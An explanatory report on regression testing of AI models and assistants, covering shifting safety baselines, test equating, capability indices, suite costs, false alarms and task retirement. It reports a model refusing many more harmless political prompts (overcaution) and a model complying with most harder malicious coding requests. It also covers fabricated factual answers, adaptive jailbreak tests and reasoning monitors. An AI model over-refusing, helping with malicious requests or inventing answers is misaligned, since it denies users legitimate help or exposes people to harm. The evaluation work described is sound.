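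Anthropic attributes the new baseline to added prompts and languages. Hindi, the added language, explains little of the rise. Refusals also rose in all six older languages, and without Hindi the figure for Opus 4.5 would still be about 0.72%. Most of the rise therefore probably comes from the new prompts, which concern powerful explosives.

The baselines changed again two months later. This table compares Opus 4.6's scores in its own card with its scores in Anthropic's April 2026 card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

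| Test of Opus 4.6 | February | April | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 99.64% | 99.27% | New category on illegal drugs; other categories reorganised |
| Appropriate behaviour in long conversations about self-harm | 82% | 64% | New graders |
| Refusal of malicious requests in Claude Code | 99.59% | 83.31% | 12 harder requests; one safeguard removed |
| Safe answers to generated, "harder" harmful requests | 99.18% | 99.19% | A fifth as many prompts |

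The only test with unchanged content and grading gave almost the same result. The self-harm score fell by 18 points, but chance may explain part of that drop, since the margins of error were 11 and 14 points.

The Claude Code test closely resembles the invented example. It had 49 malicious requests before 12 harder ones were added. Opus 4.6 scored 99.59% on the original test and 83.31% on the enlarged one. If it still refused the old requests at the same rate, it refused only about 17% of the new ones. The removed safeguard, a reminder to check files for malicious content, had given this model no extra protection. Mythos Preview scored 96.72% on the enlarged test, which is a large improvement on Opus 4.6's 83.31% but looks like a decline next to the 99.59% in the older card.

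Sometimes the model changes too, and it can keep its name through an update. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI takes comparison figures from the latest versions of earlier models and warns that values may differ slightly from those at launch. When a figure differs, an outsider can't tell how much of the change came from the model, the prompts or the grader.

### Separate tiers, suite versions and parallel runs

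The easiest remedy is to report each tier on its own line. The company's chart then shows 99% on the easy tier before and after the change, and a new line for the harder tier starts at 40%. OpenAI reports its HealthBench variants this way. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the score fell from 63.3% to 62.6% on the main test and from 42.0% to 40.1% on the Hard variant, but rose from 94.5% to 96.6% on the Consensus variant. The average of the three would have fallen by less than 0.2 points.

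The company should also give its test suite a version number and show it beside every score. The number should change whenever the company changes anything that could affect scores, including the grader, the simulated customer and the test software. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that a bug had limited its models to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, even those that could handle a million. It reran Opus 4.6 and updated the scores it had published.

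If the company stores the result of every task, it can remove a faulty task from all its past scores and recalculate them without rerunning any tests. In April 2026, OpenAI decided to drop two tests from its measure of how well a monitor can spot misbehaviour in a model's reasoning, because the graders were unreliable. An average that includes those two tests isn't comparable with one that leaves them out. Stored results don't help when tasks are added, because older versions of the assistant never attempted them.

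Before replacing an old task set, the company should run the old and new sets side by side for several releases. One release gives an unreliable baseline, because a score of 40% on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about 5 points. Several releases also show whether scores on both sets respond to the same changes. If only the old set shows a decline, it probably tests something the new set doesn't.

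In Anthropic's parallel runs, Mythos Preview did 1.4 points worse than Opus 4.6 on the main set of harmful requests, but the two did about equally well on the generated set, which was meant to be harder. Almost all of the decline came from the new drugs category, where Mythos Preview answered more than 25% of requests inappropriately, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. The generated set didn't include that category, so Anthropic would have missed the decline if it had kept only that set. Parallel runs don't have to be full size. When Anthropic cut the generated set from 5,000 prompts per category to 1,000, the margin of error for Opus 4.6 grew from 0.04 to 0.11 points.

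### Rerunning earlier versions, including withdrawn ones

To decide whether to release an update, the company only has to run it and the version now in use on the new suite and compare their scores. But an assistant that loses half a point in each of ten releases has lost five points, and none of the ten comparisons is likely to reveal the decline. To detect it, the company has to run some older versions on the new tasks too.

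When OpenAI replaced its jailbreak test with a harder one, in which the attacker adapts over several turns, it ran GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking on the new test alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking. This gave it earlier models' scores for comparison, and it found that most of the improvement had come between GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking.

Reruns are hardest when the old model is no longer in service. A company that rents its model can't rerun it once the provider has switched it off. A developer that still has the model's weights must find processors for it, restore the serving software, and check that the system behaves as it did before. Most of this work is the same for 100 tasks as for 10,000, so it makes sense to save up new tests and run them together. A rerun also requires the old system prompt and tools, because customers never used the old model with today's prompt.

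A model is much easier to test before its provider withdraws it. When the provider announces a withdrawal date, the company can run the old model on all its current tasks, plus some harder ones it hasn't started using, and keep the full outputs. If the company later changes a grader, it can regrade the stored outputs.

### Equating tests with common tasks

Exam boards can't rerun last year's students. If this year's average is lower, the questions may have been harder or the students weaker. *Test equating* separates these explanations by using some of the same questions, called *anchor items*, in both exams. Because the anchors are identical, a difference in how the two groups do on them reflects the students. The board can then work out how much harder the rest of the exam was. (Specialists often reserve "equating" for exams designed to be about equally hard, and call the general method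 "linking".)

The same method can estimate how a withdrawn version of the support assistant would have done on tasks it never attempted. Suppose it took an old suite, the current version takes a harder one, and both suites contain the same 50 anchor tasks. In the Rasch model, the logarithm of the odds of passing, ln(p/(1 − p)), equals the assistant's ability minus the task's difficulty. If the tasks within each group are equally difficult, the calculation has three steps:

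1. The old version passed 50% of the anchors, which gives log-odds of 0. The current version passes 60%, which gives 0.41, so its ability is 0.41 units higher.
2. The current version passes 45% of the new tasks, which gives log-odds of −0.20.
3. The old version's log-odds on the new tasks would have been 0.41 lower, or −0.61. That corresponds to a pass rate of about 35%.

With one trial per anchor, this estimate is nearly useless because chance alone gives it a 95% interval of about 20% to 55%. Ten trials per anchor narrow the interval to 30% to 41%.

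Anchors must be tasks that the assistant sometimes fails. In the support suite diagnosed earlier, 462 of the 500 conversations passed in all twelve releases, so they would make poor anchors. The 34 with mixed results would be much better. The anchors should also cover the same topics as the rest of the suite, and engineers should not tune the assistant on them. If the system prompt includes answers to the anchors, the scores will overstate both the new version's ability and the difficulty of the new tasks. If one anchor's pass rate jumps while the others barely move, the company should check whether that anchor has leaked.

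### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this approach to compare models tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers take the formula that gives each task a difficulty and a discrimination, and fit it to models' average scores on whole benchmarks. This puts every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations were missing. Models tested on both an easier and a harder benchmark link the two, just as shared exam questions link two groups of students. The researchers can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if the two have no benchmark in common.

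Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Benchmarks also differ in the range of ability they measure. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult on this scale, but a model must gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A test like ARC-AGI separates similar models better, but it saturates sooner as models improve.

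Epoch AI estimates all the values in the index together, so adding a benchmark can slightly change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. A company will have the same trouble placing a new tier on a scale if its assistant fails nearly every task in that tier.

Anthropic introduced its own version of Epoch AI's index with Mythos Preview, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's because the two datasets have few models and tests in common. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview. Equating can put saturated tests on a common scale but can't restore the information they have lost, so the model's score had a wide margin of error.

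That uncertainty matters because Anthropic used the index to check whether progress was speeding up. It estimated that its models were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the turning point. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a similar check gave a false positive in 38% of cases where there was no acceleration.

### Where a single scale fails

The index treats capability as a single number. Epoch AI defends this on the grounds that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ho and colleagues concede that the assumption is false and say they adopted it for simplicity. Some of the resulting errors follow a pattern. Claude models score higher than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds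 a similar pattern in programming and mathematics, though recent models have nearly closed the gap in mathematics.

The assumption is much worse for an assistant as a whole, because its accuracy, safety and tone don't have to improve together. Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.6 and refused fewer harmless requests. But Anthropic also found that it refused 13.5% of political prompts, up from 4.0%. On a test of social bias, it did worse on questions where the text contained the answer (84.6% correct, down from 90.9%). Even measures of accuracy can move in opposite directions. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's review of that model's system card, reports that the model answered more factual questions correctly than its predecessor but also made up slightly more answers. Both can happen if a model attempts questions its predecessor would have declined.

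Equating can make a regression look like a harder test. Suppose 45 of the 50 anchors test whether the support assistant finds the right order, and only 5 test its tone. A new version finds orders more reliably but is ruder to customers. It passes more anchors, so its estimated ability rises. When it then fails many of the tone tasks in the new suite, the formula assigns those tasks a high difficulty, and the company attributes the failures to harder tests rather than to the assistant's worse tone.

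Safety tests can violate the Rasch model's assumption that a more able system is more likely to pass every task. When an assistant becomes more cautious, it passes more of the tests with harmful requests but fails more of those with harmless ones, so no single ability score can describe the change.

One solution is to use several scales. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model. But each scale needs its own anchors. If the company divides 50 anchors among accuracy, safety and tone, it has about 17 for each, and a pass rate of 50% on 17 single trials has a margin of error of 24 points. Most companies would do better to report a separate pass rate for each quality. They can use equating only for accuracy, where a single scale is most plausible, and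 only when they can no longer rerun the old version.

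## The cost of running and maintaining a growing test suite

The support company wants to add tasks with long conversations and returning customers to its suite of 500. Each new task adds to the cost of every run, because the company pays to run the task and grade its output. For as long as the task exists, staff also have to keep it correct as the product changes and investigate any false alarms it causes.

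### Running and grading

A simple formula covers running and grading:

cost = tasks × trials × versions × (price of one trial + price of grading it)

The company can estimate the price of a trial from a similar benchmark. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) collected the fees that 26 agents ran up on τ-bench's airline customer service tasks, and the median was $0.44 per task. If we assume that a support conversation costs the same and that grading it with a language model costs two cents, one trial of all 500 conversations costs $230. Running this trial eleven times a day, as often as She and Lin's team runs its suite, would cost about $920,000 a year. A more careful comparison of the old and new versions, with three trials of every task on each, costs $1,380.

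Single questions cost much less to run than conversations. Anthropic ran its 140,000 generated safety prompts on four models, each with and without extended reasoning, producing 1.12 million answers. At an assumed one cent per answer and half a cent for grading, that would cost $16,800, though Anthropic runs its own models, so its real cost is probably lower. If it had stored the answers of the three older models, testing only the new one would cost $4,200. Human review costs far more per answer. Checking 1% of the 1.12 million grades by hand, at a minute each, would take 187 hours and, at $60 an hour, cost as much as generating all the answers.

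Grading a test can cost more than running it. In PaperBench, agents replicate 20 machine learning papers and are graded on 8,316 criteria. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running the agent at about $400 per paper. Grading costs $66 per paper with OpenAI's small o3-mini model, but would cost about $830 with the larger o1. Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever possible because it is fast and cheap, though code can reject valid answers that come in an unexpected form. The support company can check its order records with code at almost no cost and use a model to judge only tone and clarity.

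### Published costs of agent evaluations

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest public accounting of evaluation costs. Its 21,730 trials, with nine models on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per trial. Most of the results rest on a single trial per task. Running eight trials per task would cost about $320,000. The table lists costs by benchmark.

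| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one run | Cost per task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | 50 | median $22, highest $180 | median $0.44 | Ndzomga |
| GAIA, general assistance | 165 | median $140, highest $2,829 | median $0.85 | Ndzomga |
| Online Mind2Web, web browsing | 300 | median $276, highest $1,610 | median $0.92 | Ndzomga |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50-task version | 50 | median $163, highest $1,600 | median $3.26 | Ndzomga |
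| SWE-bench Verified, full | 500 | $715 to $935 | $1.43 to $1.87 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641 to $2,270 | $1.24 to $4.39 | Shi and colleagues |
| PaperBench | 20 | about $9,500 | about $475 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for three leading models in June 2026. Most of the other figures are for older models, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The cost of running the same benchmark also depends heavily on the model and the software around it. On Online Mind2Web, one agent cost $1,577 to run and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

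### Keeping tasks correct

If the company raises the refund limit from $100 to $150, the expected answers for some tasks become wrong, and an engineer has to check every task that involves a refund. Checking 40 such tasks at 15 minutes each takes ten hours. At $60 an hour, that costs $600, which is more than the cost of two full runs of the suite. If nobody corrects the expected answers, the new version of the assistant will fail some tasks because it follows the new policy correctly.

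The work of maintaining a test suite grows with the number of tasks, even if they seldom run. A test about refunds, for example, has to be maintained by someone who understands the refund policy, and that person often didn't write the test.

### False alarms

A company that scores 40 kinds of request in five languages makes 200 checks. If it flags every check with a p-value below 5%, a harmless release will set off about ten false alarms on average. If the checks are independent, the chance of no false alarms is about one in 28,500. Investigating ten alarms at two hours each costs $1,200, nearly as much as the careful comparison.

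The average is still ten false alarms per release if the checks are related, but the alarms then come in clusters, with few in most releases and many in some. A saturated suite produces fewer than ten, and also detects few regressions, because few of its results flip between releases and McNemar's exact test can't reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than five flips.

Even when a release causes real regressions, most of the alarms can be false. If a release damages 4 of the 200 areas and each check has an 80% chance of detecting the damage, the company gets about three true alarms and ten false ones. Staff who find that three out of four alarms are false may well stop investigating them.

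The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of checks, so each p-value must be below 0.025% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. But with no new passes, a check now needs twelve new failures to raise an alarm instead of five. The table uses the normal approximation to show how different rules affect the detection of a regression that a single check at 5% would catch 80% of the time.

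| Rule | Average false alarms in a harmless release | Chance of detecting the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Flag all 200 checks at 5% | 10 | 80% |
| Bonferroni correction | 0.05 | 16% |
| Five checks chosen in advance, at 1% each | 0.05 | 56%, if it affects one of the five |
| Flag at 5%, then rerun and require 5% again | 0.5 | 64% |

The company would need about three times as many tasks in every check to get back to 80% under the Bonferroni correction. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, say to 10%, and its threshold loosens as more checks show low p-values. In this example, the threshold is 0.05% for a lone regression and rises to 0.5% if ten checks meet it together. The method therefore helps most when a change causes regressions in many checks, and hardly at all when it causes only one.

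Rerunning the flagged checks is usually better value, since it repeats only about 5% of the comparison. The company has to rerun the old version as well as the new one. Otherwise, if the old version's first result was lucky, it will probably set off the same false alarm again.

Some test failures are caused by the test environment rather than the assistant. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that environment errors occurred in roughly 40% of runs on two of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues ran. Anthropic warns that leftover files or a memory shortage can make many trials fail together, which looks like a regression and invalidates any calculation that treats the trials as independent.

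### Lessons from software testing

Software engineers have long had test suites too large to run after every change. Yoo and Harman's 2012 survey of the research distinguishes three remedies. *Minimisation* permanently removes redundant tests, *selection* runs only the tests relevant to a change, and *prioritisation* runs every test, starting with those most likely to find a fault.

Minimisation is the riskiest approach. In some early experiments, shortened suites detected nearly as many faults as the full suite, but in others, many missed more than half of the faults the full suite had caught. A shortened suite can miss faults because two tests that run the same lines of code can still catch different mistakes.

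Selection works well in conventional software because a tool can trace which tests use the changed code. Similarly, when the support company edits the refund tool, it can run only the conversations that use that tool. But a new model or a new line in the system prompt can affect every conversation, so selection doesn't work for those changes. Prioritisation, which CASPER applies to language-model systems, is safer because it leaves no tests out, but it saves money only if the team stops at the first serious failure.

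A large test suite can produce a lot of noise through *flaky tests*, which can pass and fail on the same code. In 2016, Google engineer John Micco wrote on the company's testing blog that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree, and that about 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Google reran failures automatically and removed the flakiest tests from the set that could block a release.

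An AI team shouldn't copy that last step automatically. In ordinary software, a test that passes half the time is usually faulty, but a conversation that the assistant handles correctly only half the time may be a good task. Setting aside all 34 conversations with mixed results would discard most of the suite's sensitivity to a general decline.

### Cheap tests on every change

The easiest way to save money is to run a small set of tests after every change and the full suite only before a release. Using 100 conversations instead of 500 cuts the cost of eleven runs a day from $2,530 to $506. The danger is that developers may end up checking only the small set before a release, as happened when Anthropic approved the length limit in Claude Code.

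A team can also stop some trials early. Shi and colleagues trained two small classifiers on past runs of other agents, one to predict success and one to predict failure. Their program halts an agent as soon as either classifier's confidence is high enough, and records the prediction as the result. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs and predicted the result correctly in 95% of those. This saved 26% of the steps and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average.

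That may be accurate enough for ranking agents, but it's poorly suited to catching regressions, because 1.1 points is about the size of many declines a team wants to find. The method also depends on the rest of the run going as it has for other agents. In one of the paper's examples, the agent makes the correct repair at step 23 of 45 and then only runs tests. If a new version undid that repair at step 40, a program that stopped the run at step 23 would still record a pass.

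### Small representative subsets

tinyBenchmarks (2024) showed how far researchers could shrink a test of simple questions. The method uses earlier models' results to find groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. It then keeps one question from each group and weights it by the size of the group. With 100 of the 14,000 questions in MMLU, it estimated models' full scores with an error of about 2%. A plain random sample of 100 has a standard error of 4 to 5 points for scores between 50% and 80%.

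Later work suggests that choosing questions carefully matters less than it seemed. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of predicting a model's full score from 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks. Picking the questions at random and predicting the full score with regression cut the error by 37% compared with a plain average, while the best version of tinyBenchmarks cut it by 30%. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) also reports that a better regression method improves tinyBenchmarks' estimates.

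All these methods rely on results from models that have already been run on the full test. When Zhang and colleagues used weaker models' results to choose the subsets and then tested stronger models, most methods did no better than a random sample. One of their own methods did modestly better. A regression may cause the same problem. If refund and cancellation tasks have always passed or failed together, the method may keep only a cancellation task, and then predict that refunds still work after an engineer breaks them.

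Researchers have cut static question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but they have cut agent benchmarks only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The agent figure comes from Ndzomga, who kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks and preserved the rankings well, with an average correlation of about 0.94. Keeping only the hardest tasks gave a correlation of 0.64, because agents that fail every task can't be ranked against each other.

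A selection method that ranks different agents well may not rank versions of one assistant as reliably. In Ndzomga's hardest setting, where the agents used unfamiliar software, even the best selection methods misordered about one pair in ten. Most of those pairs probably had similar scores, as successive versions of an assistant nearly always do. Ndzomga also advises against the method when fewer than 10% of tasks fall in the middle band, and only 34 tasks in the support suite, or 7%, have mixed results.

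Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks and found no reduction that is safe in every case. A subset of tasks can preserve the overall ranking and still reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Ling, Lin and colleagues recommend leaving a comparison undecided when the remaining tasks can't separate the two systems.

### Adaptive testing

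An adaptive test chooses each task according to how the system did on the previous ones. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the results of 102 models to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. After each answer, their program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative question for that ability. Questions get harder after correct answers and easier after wrong ones.

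The adaptive method was tested on six models at many points during training, to see how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same skill. With ten adaptively chosen questions per benchmark, the predicted rank was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for ten random questions. With 500 questions, the difference was much smaller (8.3 against 9.1). The method also delayed saturation. Near the end of one model's training, its ordinary score on a common-sense test had stopped rising, but the adaptive estimate of its ability kept improving.

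The program can also stop the test when its estimate is precise enough. Testing one model took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a similar rule, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500.

Adaptive testing suits a developer who wants to measure general ability cheaply. It suits regression testing less well, because two versions may get different tasks, and the company then can't compare them task by task. A strong assistant would also rarely be given an easy refund request, so the test could miss a broken refund tool. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the difficulty estimates go out of date. The method rates all the questions that none of the 102 models could answer as equally hard, so it can't distinguish degrees of progress on them by a new, stronger model. The company can keep much of the benefit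 by giving both versions the same set of tasks, chosen near its assistant's current level.

### When to retire a task

Adding tasks brings diminishing returns. *Enough is enough* points out that precision grows in proportion to the number of tasks only if they have nothing in common beyond the ability they measure. The company therefore learns less from the fortieth refund conversation than from the first. By this reasoning, the first tasks to remove are those that every version passes. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly discards items on which models' results are practically identical.

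Removing safety tests that always pass is risky. A test may always pass because the safeguard it checks has always worked, and it may be the only test that would fail if the safeguard broke.

A single passing example can also leave the fault undetected. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, turned easy maths problems into templates and generated about 100,000 variations of each. Failures were rare but concentrated. On a problem about coloured balls, 82% of one small model's errors came when a particular fraction was 2/7, so a test that used any other fraction would have made the problem look safe. Even among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

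Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes ten million random trials. At the support company's prices, that would cost $4.6 million. Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer trials, because their program learned which inputs caused failures and tried those more often. The reduction was much smaller in other cases, only fourfold in one, and they tested only small models on maths. Still, the company could vary the names, dates and amounts in its most important tasks at little cost.

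To decide which tasks to keep, the company can estimate what a task is worth per year:

value = q × u × D

Here q is the chance that some change will break the behavior the task checks, u is the chance that no other test would catch the fault, and D is the damage if the fault reaches customers. The task is worth keeping if the product of q, u and D exceeds the cost of running and maintaining it. Planted faults help estimate u. When the engineers switched off the refund tool, 38 conversations that had previously passed failed, so each one adds little protection against that fault because the others would also catch it.

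Suppose the company tests prompt edits the day they go live and larger changes before a weekly release. Including 15 minutes of upkeep, a task costs about $1,860 a year if it runs on every change and $160 if it runs only in the weekly comparison. The values below are invented.

| Task that always passes | q | u | D | Value per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple refund, one of 38 that fail together | 5% | 1% | $50,000 | $25 | Archive |
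| Cancelling a gift order, with one similar task | 5% | 30% | $20,000 | $300 | Run before each release |
| Refusing to reveal another customer's address, the only such task | 1% | 90% | $500,000 | $4,500 | Run on every change |

The address task belongs in the daily set because even a few hours of that fault could do serious damage. The refund task can be removed, but the company has to recalculate after each removal. Each of the 38 looks redundant while the others exist, so applying the rule to all of them at once would leave refunds untested. The estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. They are good enough to sort the clear cases, but no company should rely on them to remove the last test for a serious fault.

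For the whole suite, the result might look like this:

| Set | Contents | Tasks | Yearly running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 34 with mixed results, 20 sole guards against serious faults, 46 covering ordinary situations | 100 | $185,000 |
| Weekly, before a release | The 100 above, 246 others that always pass, 4 repaired tasks | 350 | $50,000 |
| Archive, run twice a year and before a change of model | Near-duplicates | 150 | about $1,000 |

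Running a smaller set daily and a larger one weekly costs about a quarter of the $920,000 needed to run everything on every change. The company could spend part of the difference on 100 new long conversations. Even at $1 per trial, running them on every change and in the weekly comparison would cost about $430,000 a year. The main drawback is that a fault affecting only some cancellations might go unnoticed until the weekly run.

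### Who owns the suite

Anthropic tried several ways of dividing responsibility for evaluations and found that it worked best to have a dedicated team own the shared testing software while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks and run the evaluations themselves. It encourages product managers, customer success managers and even salespeople to contribute tasks, with Claude Code doing the programming, because they know best what customers need. This is the company's own judgement, and it gives no figures comparing the arrangements.

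The division helps with upkeep because a support manager will notice a change to the refund limit before an infrastructure engineer does. But it also makes the suite grow, because many people can add tasks and nobody in particular has a reason to remove them. The support company could require each new task to list an owner, the complaint or risk behind it, and a review date. If the owner of the address task leaves, someone else will then know why it exists before deciding that it's a waste of money because it has passed for two years.
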